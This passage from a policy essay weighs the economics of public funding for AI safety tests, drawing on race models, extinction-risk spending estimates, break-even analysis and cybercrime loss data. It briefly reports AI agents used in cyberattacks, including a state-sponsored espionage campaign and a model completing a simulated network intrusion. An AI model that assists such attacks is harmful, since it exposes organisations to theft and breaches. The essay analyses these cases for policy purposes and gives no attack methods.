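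The model can still support a case for public funding. Under both the tax in advance and the two-stage rule, the regulator needs its own estimate of the harm, which it has for free in the model. A real regulator has to obtain that estimate, and if it comes from the developer, it will reflect the optimism that the policy was meant to correct. This matters most when a release can't be undone, such as when anyone can download the system. A limited release is then no use as an experiment, and the regulator has to allow or forbid the system based on what it already knows. Closed tests are one of the few ways it could learn more before deciding. This supports public funding for the regulator's own tests, but not for the developers' tests.

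### Waiting while the damage is still unknown

A society that doesn't know how harmful a technology is can also adopt it slowly and learn about the risks along the way. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies how fast different sectors of an economy should adopt a technology whose risks become clearer over time. According to the summary in *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), adoption should be gradual and convex, meaning slow at first and faster later. Caution is more valuable early on, when there is most left to learn and society can still avoid depending on a technology that turns out to be harmful.

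Guerreiro and colleagues point out that in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the knowledge arrives simply as time passes. The model therefore supports restraining adoption, and it contains no test that a government could require or buy. But it can still be used to illustrate what a test could be worth. Suppose a system would bring its users $100 million of benefits a month, and a year of waiting would show whether it was safe. If a $30 million test could show the same thing in two months, and the system proved safe, its users would gain $1 billion of benefits over the ten months they would otherwise have spent waiting.

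If AI's harms can be discovered only through use, society learns nothing about them by waiting. Guerreiro and colleagues cite work by Gans in which people learn about the harms by adopting AI, so learning can be a reason to adopt it faster, provided that society can reverse the decision. Closed tests offer an alternative to the extent that they can reveal the same harms without exposing the public to them.

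### Racing past a free test

Choi and colleagues, in their Toulouse School of Economics working paper, consider two developers that each have a system nearly ready. Each can release it now, or spend the first period testing and release it in the second. Early release shows for certain whether a system is safe, but only by letting any harm happen. A developer that releases first keeps more than half of the customers when its rival arrives.

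This example applies their formulas to invented figures. The market is worth $1 billion per period. The two systems are so alike that either both are safe or both are dangerous, with a 10% chance that they are dangerous. If they are dangerous, the developers on the market owe a total of $10 billion in damages. The test is free and never wrong. A developer that releases alone in the first period keeps 70% of the market in the second.

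| Expected profit of one developer | Its rival tests first | Its rival releases at once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It tests first | $450m | $270m |
| It releases at once | $530m | $400m |

A developer earns more by releasing at once, whatever its rival does. Both therefore skip the test and earn $400 million each, though they would have earned $450 million each if both had waited.

Government funding for this test would change nothing, because the test is already free. A law requiring both developers to test before release would leave each $50 million better off and also protect the public. Choi and colleagues' model therefore supports requiring tests but offers almost no reason to pay for them. They recommend setting liability at the right level, reducing the advantage of being first, and regulating directly where those measures fall short.

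Public money might still help if it made testing faster. A shorter test would presumably shrink the head start of a developer that skipped it, though Choi and colleagues treat the head start as fixed. If releasing first secured only 55% of the later market, both developers in the example would choose to wait.

Better tests alone do not reliably stop developers from racing to release. In the model, a more accurate test makes early release less attractive to each developer, but it also makes waiting the better choice for the two jointly, so the gap between what they do and what would be best for both can widen or narrow. When tests are good, similarity between the systems makes the race worse. If one system is safe, the other probably is too, and a head start matters more when a rival is likely to release as well.

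When tests are poor, similar systems can cause the opposite problem. Each developer may delay release and let the other find out, at its own expense, whether systems like theirs are safe. Society may then get useful products later than it should. A better test could reduce this delay, since a developer would have less need to learn from its rival's release. Only this part of the model might support a case for buying better tests, and Choi and colleagues don't make that case.

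### When more resources make a race safer

Developers also race to build systems, long before they consider releasing them. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies competing to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. Each company divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would hurt everyone. In the model, when the industry's resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed and the risk rises.

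Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk depends on how many companies there are. Below a critical number, the companies expect to gain from AGI, and extra resources can lower the risk because developers with more to spend can put more into safety alongside capability, according to an account from the authors' university (UChicago Harris, 2026). Above that number, the effect on risk reverses, and the companies race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because they would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not they took part.

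If a government grants a developer $50 million for tests it would have run anyway, the developer has $50 million more to spend on whatever it likes. That extra money might make the race safer if there are only a few developers, but more dangerous if there are many. The model doesn't show which case applies to today's industry. Governments can avoid most of the problem by providing support that a developer can't divert, such as a government laboratory that runs tests nobody else would have run.

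Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that several other policies can help in some circumstances, including mergers, ways for a company to bind itself to caution, and a careful public project that competes with the private ones. Such a project would be public spending on safety, but the money would go to building AGI rather than testing other people's systems. Their model doesn't specifically support paying for tests or requiring them, and is more of a warning about how to pay for them.

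Tests can also fail to slow a race between AI companies. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies a race model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. In Gan's model, audits can lower the risk by increasing safety work, but each company still gains as much as before from going faster.

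Gan's scenario has three companies and assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if they work at full speed. Requiring every company to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety lowers that chance to about 54%, while a shared limit on the pace of research lowers it to about 4%. Because the 75% is an assumption and not an estimate from data, the comparison matters more than the exact percentages. It favours a shared limit on pace over paying for tests or requiring them.

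However, tests could help such a limit hold. Gan cites a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two companies find it harder to keep to a safe pace when they can hide what their systems can do. An independent tester that reported each system's abilities would remove some of that secrecy, whoever paid for the tests.

### Whether public money replaces private money

Suppose the five developers had already agreed to pool $30 million for their biology tests when the government offered to buy the same tests for them. They would accept, and taxpayers would pay the $30 million instead of the developers, but the amount of testing would stay the same. Economists call this crowding out, and it also occurred in the earlier example of mitigation spending.

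A fall in private spending isn't always a loss, though. If the developers had not agreed to pool resources, each would have kept spending $10 million on its own cruder tests. Public tests costing $30 million would let them drop all of those, so private spending would fall by $50 million, and society would get better tests and save $20 million. Esposito and Zhang see this kind of waste among organisations that use AI, many of which pay separately for human reviewers and safety checks to solve much the same problem and share little of what they learn.

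The crowding-out objection to public testing is therefore strongest where a developer has its own reasons to test, such as finding faults that would drive customers away. It is weakest for tests whose benefits go almost entirely to strangers, because developers would have paid for few of them, and for tests that draw on government secrets, because developers could not have built them. A government can also reduce the problem by requiring developers to keep up their own testing as a condition of help. None of these models measures how far developers would cut back.

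### What remains after a pass

Passing a test makes a system less likely to be dangerous, and Choi and colleagues' model gives a formula for how much less. Let *λ* be the chance that a system is dangerous before the test, and *β* the chance that the test catches a dangerous system. The test never fails a safe one. After a pass, the chance that the system is dangerous is

*λ*(1 − *β*)/(1 − *βλ*).

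If a system has a 20% chance of being dangerous and the test catches 70% of dangerous systems, a pass lowers that chance to 7%. That is a large improvement but far from proof of safety. People who treat an official pass as proof may take less care than before.

If developers drop other precautions after a system passes a test, the added harm can exceed the benefit of the test. Suppose a system has a 20% chance of being dangerous, a dangerous system would do $1 billion of harm, and precautions such as a slow release and close monitoring prevent three quarters of that harm. Without a test, the expected harm is 20% of $250 million, or $50 million. A test that misses 30% of dangerous systems reduces the chance of releasing one to 6%. The expected harm then falls to $15 million if everyone keeps up the precautions, but rises to $60 million if everyone drops them after a pass. In general, a test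 that leads everyone to drop the precautions increases expected harm when the fraction of dangerous systems it misses (here 30%) is larger than the fraction of harm the precautions would have let through (here 25%). Dropping the precautions also saves money, which this calculation leaves out.

The objection applies as much to required tests as to publicly funded ones, and also to a developer's own. Customers probably trust an official result more than a company's assurance about its own product, so a mistaken official result can do more harm. AISI's refusal to certify systems as safe should reduce this danger, but a newspaper or customer may still treat a clean report as approval.

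The problem gets worse as tests wear out. Esposito and Zhang warn that regulators who rely on worn-out tests may approve systems whose real abilities and risks differ from what the scores indicate. A pass looks the same as it did when the test was new. If *β* in the example fell from 70% to 30%, a system that passed would still have a 15% chance of being dangerous, and if people still dropped their precautions after a pass, the expected harm would reach $140 million, nearly three times the expected harm with no test. A government that pays to build a test, or writes one into law, therefore also has to pay for its replacement or make somebody else pay.

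## Estimates of how much spending would be justified

Government spending on repeatedly rebuilding tests is justified only if the results prevent enough harm. Some economists put a value on the lives that AI endangers and calculate how much a society should spend to protect them. Others use break-even analysis, which starts with the cost of a programme and asks how much harm it would have to prevent to pay for itself. The published estimates concern safety work in general, so applying them to testing takes extra steps.

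### Putting a price on the risk of extinction

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, begins by comparing AI risk to Covid-19. The disease had a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and the United States gave up nearly 4% of its GDP as people cut back on economic activity to avoid it. Many experts think advanced AI is at least as likely to kill any given person over the next decade, so spending a similar share of GDP to prevent that might be reasonable. Jones concedes that the pandemic was short and that nobody has shown 4% to be the right amount.

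When US agencies weigh safety rules, they value preventing a death at about $10 million. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of GDP per head (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, that comes to roughly 5% of GDP a year. But this is what people would pay to eliminate the whole risk, and real spending might remove only a little of it.

Jones's model therefore includes the effectiveness of the spending. A society divides its income between consumption and mitigation, and at the end of a period of about ten years AI either kills everyone or doesn't. At the best level of spending,

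spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × remaining risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, and $10 million is about 180 years' worth for an average American. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

For the full calculation, Jones assumes that the risk falls with spending along the same kind of curve as *p*(*m*) in the earlier worked example, except that some risk remains however much people spend. In the baseline, the risk is 1%, unlimited spending would remove half of it, and spending one year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The baseline also gives no weight to future generations. The table shows the best level of spending when one assumption changes at a time.

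| Assumption | Best yearly spending (share of GDP) |
| --- | --- |
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

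More effective mitigation can justify less spending, as in the 80% row, because the job is finished sooner.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk at random between 0% and 2% and varying the other assumptions widely. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% (about $290 billion a year for the United States) in 65% of the simulations, zero in 33%, and between zero and 1% in under 2%. The best level falls to zero if, for example, the baseline risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, or if mitigation is a fifth as effective.

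### A problem with the annual figures

The percentages in Jones's March 2025 draft seem much too high for its assumptions. In the baseline, spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs each person about 1.6 years of income and lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. After Jones's adjustments for discounting and for the years people will already have lived by then, a life is worth about 120 years of income, so the reduction is worth about 0.4 years of income, a quarter of what it costs.

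The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The model measures spending in ten-year periods and the value of life in single years, which makes mitigation look ten times as cost-effective as it is. With both in years, the first dollar spent in the baseline buys about 42 cents' worth of safety, and optimal spending is zero. By a rough calculation, some spending is worthwhile in about 15% of the simulations instead of 67%.

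With the units matched and everything else as in the baseline, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk over the decade exceeds about 2.4%, and at 5% the best amount is about 8% of GDP a year. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. Very large spending is still defensible if those figures apply to the coming decade, but defending it at a 1% risk would require evidence that mitigation works better than Jones assumes.

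### How much consumption a planner would give up

AI could also make people far richer, and the value of that wealth affects how much risk is worth accepting. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask what a benevolent planner acting for all of humanity would do. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes human extinction or something comparably bad.) They find that the planner would pay a great deal to reduce this risk, and might choose not to build the most powerful AI if some risk could not be eliminated.

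This result depends on the utility function, the formula for how much people value each level of consumption. If utility has no upper limit, enough wealth can outweigh almost any risk of extinction, but if it has one, extra wealth eventually adds almost nothing to the value of being alive.

A simplified example shows how much it matters whether the value of a year of life has a ceiling. Let *c* be consumption as a multiple of today's, and compare two formulas for that value: 6 − 1/*c*, which can never exceed 6, and 5 + ln(*c*), which has no ceiling. At today's level of consumption, both give 5 and put the same value on a small increase in consumption. If AI made everyone 100 times richer, the first formula would give 5.99 and the second about 9.6.

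| | Bounded: 6 − 1/*c* | Unbounded: 5 + ln(*c*) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of a year of life after AI | 5.99 | 9.61 |
| Largest extinction risk worth accepting for the wealth | 17% | 48% |
| Share of consumption worth giving up permanently to remove a 1% risk | 86% | 9% |

Growiec and Prettner regard bounded utility as the realistic case. They find that unbounded utility can reverse the planner's decision about whether to build the technology, but that the planner would still pay a remarkable amount to reduce the risk. The example is consistent with this, since 9% of everyone's consumption is still an enormous sum.

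One analysis concludes that the world invests far too little in AI safety research. Its scenarios cover AI systems taking control but leave out accidents and deliberate misuse, so the total danger could be greater. Even if a planner would give up 86% of consumption to remove a risk, that doesn't show that any laboratory can reduce it, and the planner should not fund one that can't.

### Working backwards from the cost

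Break-even analysis calculates how much a programme would have to achieve to justify its cost, which avoids having to predict what it will achieve. For example, a hypothetical $10 billion research programme would break even if it prevented 1% of $1 trillion in losses, and readers can judge whether 1% is plausible. RAND, an American research organisation, used this method in a March 2026 study of whether a major national investment in research on AI trustworthiness could be justified under a range of assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs.

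Smaller incidents could also add up to large losses. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects AI accidents and misuse to become a regular part of life, much as accidents are with other complicated technologies. Jackson's earlier work with Frelinger at RAND described plausible incidents costing anywhere from millions to billions of dollars. None of these would be a national disaster, but 200 incidents costing $500 million each would total $100 billion. An argument based on such incidents can persuade people who think talk of extinction is far-fetched.

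Jones, the RAND study, and Growiec and Prettner all estimate the value of mitigation or research as a whole. A government could accept all their conclusions and spend the money on stronger computer security or vaccine factories instead of testing AI systems.

### Break-even for a testing body

Suppose a government testing body costs $100 million a year, which is ten times CAISI's budget and somewhat more than AISI's, based on the comparison in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Suppose too that cybercrime and fraud cost $500 billion a year, a round number because many victims never report their losses. The body would cover its budget by reducing those losses by $100 million, or 0.02%. If it worked only on preventing a $1 trillion disaster, then to break even it would have to lower the yearly chance of that disaster by 0.01 percentage points, for example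 from 0.10% to 0.09%.

Both targets seem easy to meet, partly because the losses are so large. Any $100 million programme aimed at cybercrime and fraud, such as training more police officers to investigate it, would also cover its cost by reducing losses by 0.02%. Much of the $500 billion in losses also has nothing to do with new AI systems. If those systems were responsible for $10 billion of it, the testing body would have to prevent 1% of that amount to cover its cost.

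A test prevents harm only through a chain of events. It has to reveal a danger that others would have missed, somebody has to act on the result, and the action has to avoid harm that would otherwise have happened. This applies the value of information to a public tester. For one year,

net benefit = *D* × *A* × *H* − *W* − *C*.

*D* is the chance that the body finds a serious danger that the developer and its outside evaluators would have missed. *A* is the chance that someone then acts on the finding, and *H* is the harm avoided if they do. *W* is the loss from the extra delay the tests cause, including for systems that turn out to be safe, and *C* is the body's budget.

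This example uses invented figures. A public testing body with an annual budget of $100 million has a 5% chance each year of finding a dangerous flaw in an AI system. There is a 40% chance that someone acts on the finding, which would avoid $20 billion of harm. Once a year, a false alarm delays a safe system by a month and costs its users $100 million. The expected harm avoided is 5% × 40% × $20 billion, or $400 million a year. Subtracting the budget and the cost of the delay leaves a net benefit of $200 million a year. To break even, the body would have to prevent $200 million of expected harm a year, twice its budget.

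For the rare disaster, suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year that a developer is about to release a system that would cause $1 trillion of harm. The public test has a 50% chance of catching the danger after others have missed it, someone acts on the result 40% of the time, and the action prevents half of the expected harm. The test then removes 0.1% × 50% × 40% × 50%, or 0.01 percentage points, of risk. This is worth $100 million a year, which just covers the budget and leaves nothing to offset the cost of delayed releases. Even with these fairly good success rates, the testing body would therefore lose money if this were the only danger it guarded against and the annual chance were below 0.1%.

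### Which number matters most

*D*, *A* and *H* are multiplied together, so halving any one of them halves the expected harm avoided. In the example with the $20 billion danger, that would reduce the net benefit to zero. Someone who overestimates all three by a factor of two will overestimate the harm avoided by a factor of eight.

These values differ in importance because some are more uncertain than others. The next table varies one value at a time across a range that seems plausible and keeps the others as in that example.

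| Value | Low | Middle | High | Net benefit per year, worst to best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of finding a danger others would miss (*D*) | 0.5% | 5% | 20% | −$160m to $1.4bn |
| Chance that someone acts (*A*) | 10% | 40% | 80% | −$100m to $600m |
| Harm avoided (*H*) | $1bn | $20bn | $100bn | −$180m to $1.8bn |
| Cost of delay (*W*) | nothing | $100m | $1bn | −$700m to $300m |

The estimate is most sensitive to the harm avoided, closely followed by the chance that the tests find a problem others would miss. But a long delay causes the largest loss. If the tests never find anything, the public loses the $100 million budget and the $100 million cost of false alarms. It loses far more if the tests hold back a system worth $1 billion a month to its users for one month. A testing body can avoid most of the cost of delay by running its tests alongside the developer's own and finishing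 no later.

The harm avoided depends on how soon another system poses the same danger. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, concludes that export controls and similar measures can delay the spread of dangerous AI but may not contain it permanently. The same limit applies when a government holds back one developer's system. Suppose an ability would add $40 billion a year to the cost of cybercrime, and new safeguards keep it from criminals until a rival releases a similar system without them. If that takes six months, the safeguards avoid $20 billion of harm, the figure in the example. If it takes one month, they avoid $3.3 billion, and the testing body costs more than it saves. With the other values unchanged, the delay must last at least three months for the testing body to break even. A delay can avoid more harm than this suggests if people use it to repair the weaknesses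 that criminals would have attacked.

Of the factors in the table, the chance that someone acts on a finding changes the estimate least, but a government may be able to raise it cheaply. Going from 40% to 80% adds $400 million a year, four times the body's budget, and might require only a rule that a regulator must respond to serious findings. Recent American practice has made action less likely in at least one respect. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. Officials can still act on an unpublished result, but customers cannot use it to choose a safer product, and victims cannot cite it in court.

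The chance of a find is also lower than a tester's count of reported problems might suggest. *D* excludes dangers that the developer would have found a week later and those it would have found if it hadn't cut its own testing when the public tester arrived. Measuring *D* directly would take something like an experiment in which public testers examined only some systems and the developers recorded what they had found beforehand.

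### Made-up numbers

All these estimates depend on probabilities that were chosen rather than measured. No AI extinction has occurred from which to calculate a rate, and surveys of researchers collect opinions. Jones's simulations cover a wide range of assumptions, but their average still depends on the values used. When Jones raised the maximum risk from 2% to 10%, the average best level of spending rose from 8.1% to 20.7% of GDP. The share of simulations in which the best level was zero, 33%, also depends on these values, so it should not be read as the probability that spending is pointless.

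Break-even analysis still depends on a guess about how much testing reduces risk, but it makes that guess easier to inspect. Two people can agree that a testing body must reduce the risk of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.01 percentage points to justify its cost, yet have no way to settle whether it will. Even for cybercrime, where there is plenty of data, a 0.02% fall in losses would be far too small to distinguish from normal yearly variation. The method is most useful for ruling out programmes that would have to prevent more harm than anyone expects to happen, since these would waste money whatever the exact probabilities.

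The effectiveness of the spending is at least as uncertain as the risk, and it gets less attention. Jones assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove between 0% and 99% of the removable risk, with every value in that range equally likely. The simulations therefore cannot be used to tell which kinds of safety work are effective. On the baseline assumptions, $100 million of American spending would remove about two millionths of the removable risk. The actual effect could be far larger if a good test stopped one dangerous release, or zero if the test was bad.

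### The first dollar and the next one

Even a reliable estimate of the total value of safety work would not give the value of spending a little more. The forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (an OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten) compares Jones's results with the roughly $100 million spent worldwide on AI safety in 2024, and infers that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times as much. If Jones's figures hold, the comparison suggests that the field is too small, but it doesn't show that anyone could put thousands of times as much money to good use, since experts who can design a hard biology test are scarce and take years to train.

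A testing body's budget can likewise pass a break-even test and still be too large. Suppose the first $100 million a year prevents $400 million of harm, the second prevents another $120 million, and the third another $40 million. A budget of $300 million then prevents $560 million of harm, well above its cost. But the last $100 million costs $60 million more than the harm it prevents, so the government should stop at $200 million.

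Returns to spending on testing can rise at first. If a test needs $30 million of equipment and staff before it produces any result, a budget of $20 million achieves nothing, and the next $10 million is worth a great deal. A very small public tester may therefore achieve little even where a larger one would be worth funding. To choose a budget, a government needs to know what it would learn from the next test and who would use the result, which it cannot work out from a share of GDP.

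## Losses that are counted: cybercrime and fraud

A developer may spend too little on mitigation because it bears only a small share of the losses, or because it underestimates how likely they are. Frequent losses ought to make underestimation less likely, and victims report cybercrime about a million times a year in the United States alone. But the records rarely identify the AI system a criminal used, and even a developer that knows the total losses can leave other people to bear them.

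### Two counts, thirty times apart

The best-known count comes from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which takes reports mostly from Americans. It recorded 859,532 complaints and $16.6 billion in losses for 2024. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion.

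The FBI adds up the money that victims say they lost. Its total leaves out most of the world, most of the cost of repairs and prevention, and everyone who never complains. Lukosiute and colleagues adjust it for underreporting and for losses outside the United States. A former head of IC3 estimated that only 10% to 12% of American victims filed a complaint in 2016, which suggests multiplying by about ten. The world economy is 3.8 times the size of America's. Multiplying the FBI's $16.6 billion by both gives a worldwide estimate of $631 billion. If victims reported 90% of their losses, the estimate would be $70 billion. The share of losses reported is probably higher than the share of crimes reported, since people who lose a lot have more reason to complain.

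Because so much depends on that rate, Lukosiute and colleagues base their estimate on surveys, which ask a sample of people whether they were victims.

| Part of the estimate | Where it comes from | Yearly cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Money lost by individuals | A 2020 survey of about 10,000 American adults, scaled up to the world | $200bn |
| Losses and repairs at businesses and public bodies | A 2025 British survey of 2,180 businesses, scaled up to the world | $200bn |
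| Prevention | Half of worldwide spending on computer security, to avoid counting repairs twice | $100bn |

The scaling relies heavily on judgement. In the British survey, 43% of businesses had suffered an attack in the past year, 16% of those had been harmed, and the worst incident had cost the harmed businesses £8,260 on average. Averaged across all businesses, that is $726 each. The survey did not cover the cost of other incidents, so Lukosiute and colleagues triple the figure. They then multiply it by the number of British employers, by 1.8 to include the public sector, and by 32 to cover the world. The result is about $180 billion, which they round up. If the worst incident were the only costly one, the figure would be $60 billion. If all of the roughly 20 attacks a year on a typical victim were equally costly, it would be $1.2 trillion. They think the true figure is much closer to the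 low end.

The estimate of individuals' losses assumes that the six types of crime covered by the American survey make up 30% of cybercrime against individuals, but the accompanying table gives their share in 2024 as 14%. Using 14% would raise individuals' losses to about $440 billion and the total to about $740 billion, which is still within the interval.

A British figure is another reason to think the estimate for organisations may be low. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's computer security agency, says that malicious activity costs the country's organisations almost $20 billion a year, according to Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*. The survey method implies about $5.6 billion for Britain. The two figures may cover different costs, but surveys also tend to miss rare, expensive attacks, and this survey had cost data from fewer than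 80 large companies. The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover alone caused more than $260 million of direct losses, nearly 5% of the $5.6 billion.

So $500 billion is a reasonable round number for a break-even calculation, provided nobody treats it as a measurement. Much larger figures are less reliable. One of RAND's 2018 models produced an estimate of $22.5 trillion, about a fifth of the world economy, by assuming in effect that every company loses the same share of its revenue as the victims of about 900 serious incidents did.

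### How much of it is due to AI

AI would have to raise cybercrime losses by about 20% to add $100 billion a year, a level of harm that some developers' safety rules have treated as catastrophic. Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that the data are too poor to detect a change of that size directly.

Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI rose 26% in 2025, to $20.9 billion, and fraud accounted for 85% of them, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports that the number of complaints rose 17%, to 1,008,597. The average loss per complaint therefore rose about 7%. More crime, more reporting and better tools for criminals could each have produced these increases.

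The FBI has also begun to count crimes involving AI separately. It attributed $893 million of the 2025 losses to these crimes, based on more than 22,000 complaints that mentioned AI, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. That is about 4% of all reported losses. The bureau warns that the true figure could be higher, which seems likely because victims can only report AI use they notice, and they may not be able to tell whether AI wrote an email. But the count could also overstate the harm AI causes, since some of these victims would have fallen for the same scam without it.

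On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers direct AI agents using software that security firms originally developed to test their clients' defences. They pair it with cheap open models, which anyone can download, or with illegally resold access to closed ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the company Infrawatch has found such software running on 8,105 machines. The NCSC stressed that the attackers exploit weaknesses that are not new, such as default passwords and badly configured systems.

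Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* cites Verizon figures in which attackers began 31% of breaches by exploiting a software flaw, up from 20% a year earlier. This fits with AI helping attackers find and use flaws faster, but it is weak evidence by itself, because the share would also rise if attackers stole fewer passwords.

AI developers have information about misuse that victims lack. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on hacking. In November 2025 it disclosed that a state-sponsored group had used its coding agent against about thirty organisations. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the AI did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work and that a few of the break-ins succeeded. Anthropic could investigate because the attackers were using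 its service. When criminals run an open model on their own machines, its developer has no record of what they do.

### Calculating the harm from one model

If total losses can't show what a particular model adds, the alternative is to calculate it from the parts. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, do this for Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic gave to selected users in April 2026, by asking what would happen if anyone could use it. For each type of attack,

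yearly harm = attempts × chance of success × harm per success.

In the assumed baseline without AI, criminals make 80 million attempts a year to steal login details by phishing (sending deceptive messages). One in ten succeeds and does $10,000 of harm, for a total of $80 billion. In the assumed scenario with AI, the model adds 20% more attempts, or 16 million, of which 12% succeed. The extra harm is 16 million × 12% × $10,000, or $19.2 billion. The table gives three of the ten types of attack in the estimate.

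| Type of attack | Attempts without AI | Extra attempts with AI | Success rate of the extra attempts | Harm per success | Extra harm per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phishing for login details | 80 million | 20% | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2bn |
| Deceiving staff into sending money | 2 million | 15% | 20% | $250,000 | $15bn |
| Taking over a large company's network for ransom | 50,000 | 10% | 60% | $4 million | $12bn |
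| All ten types | | | | | $67.9bn |

Only the 60% success rate in this table comes from a test of the model. In a simulation by AISI, Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval runs from 26% to 88%, and a simulated network only roughly represents those of real companies. Anterola and colleagues also estimate the success rate by multiplying the chances of getting through each stage of an attack, which gives 8.4%. They acknowledge that they can't yet explain the sevenfold difference.

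The $500 billion baseline is Lukosiute and colleagues' estimate. The other inputs are the researchers' own judgements. They chose the attempts, success rates and harms without AI to make the ten types add up to $500 billion, so the individual rows are not separate evidence. They also had no measurements of how many extra attacks AI would produce.

The total depends more on the guesses than on the test result. If the model had failed all ten attempts in the simulation, the calculation would still give $49.9 billion of extra harm. Using 8.4% instead of 60% gives about $52 billion. Nearly three quarters of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing, common malware and similar crimes, which need little of the skill that AISI's simulation measures. A government that wanted a better estimate of the total would learn more from testing how much AI helps an ordinary fraudster than from building another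 difficult hacking exercise.

The calculation also assumes that existing criminals would carry on without the model, since it applies the higher success rates only to the extra attempts. If existing criminals used the model too, and did as well with it, the same inputs would give about $164 billion. However, the calculation also ignores defenders' use of AI. Anterola and colleagues show that if better defences cancelled three quarters of the harm from the less skilled attacks, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

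They place weight on only one conclusion, that releasing such a model to the public would add more than $1 billion of harm a year. This is fairly safe, since it holds if AI raises worldwide cybercrime by just 0.2%. Their estimates for more cautious releases, $39.3 billion of extra harm with ordinary safety filters and $0.3 billion with access restricted to vetted customers, depend on further guesses. To get below $1 billion, a developer's safeguards would have to cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what they would have under a public release. Nobody has shown that any existing safeguards achieve this. A tester could help find out by measuring, for instance, how often impostors pass identity checks.

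### Why the figures don't make developers pay

Suppose a fraudster takes $20,000 from someone, which is close to the average loss in the FBI's 2025 complaints. To recover the money from an AI developer, the victim would have to show that the fraudster used AI, that it was this developer's system, and that the fraud would have failed without it. If the chances of proving these were 10%, 50% and 20% (invented figures, each assuming the earlier points were proved), the victim would have a 1% chance of proving all three. The claim would be worth $200, far less than a lawyer would cost. Even if 50,000 people had lost a total of $1 billion this way, suing might not be worthwhile for any of them, and a more accurate national total would not help them recover the money.

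Even when a cyberattack is traced, the developer of the technology used in it may not have to pay. Surnow explains in *Who Pays?*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, that American lawsuits after a cyberattack usually target the company that was attacked. Equifax paid a settlement of $575 million to $700 million over its data breach and had to spend at least $1 billion on better security. The software company SolarWinds, by contrast, was not held liable when attackers spread through its product in 2020. Whether AI developers are liable for crimes committed with their models is unsettled. Anthropic faced no legal consequences for the 2025 espionage campaign, even though it had identified its own system as the one the attackers used.

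That case is awkward for the idea that better data would fix developers' incentives. Here the developer, the system and the targets were all known, and the borne share still appears to have been close to zero. (Anthropic did have to investigate the campaign, and may have lost some reputation.)

The data do help the people who already bear the losses from cybercrime. IC3 uses complaints to spot new kinds of fraud and to alert banks, which can sometimes freeze the stolen money. Lukosiute and colleagues report that the FBI can freeze or recover roughly 70% of the funds in certain domestic cases of email fraud against businesses. Loss records also help companies decide what to protect and insurers decide what to charge. The data therefore give potential victims a reason to spend on defence, but they give the developer one only if somebody can make it pay for the losses.

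### Do defenders need publicly funded tests?

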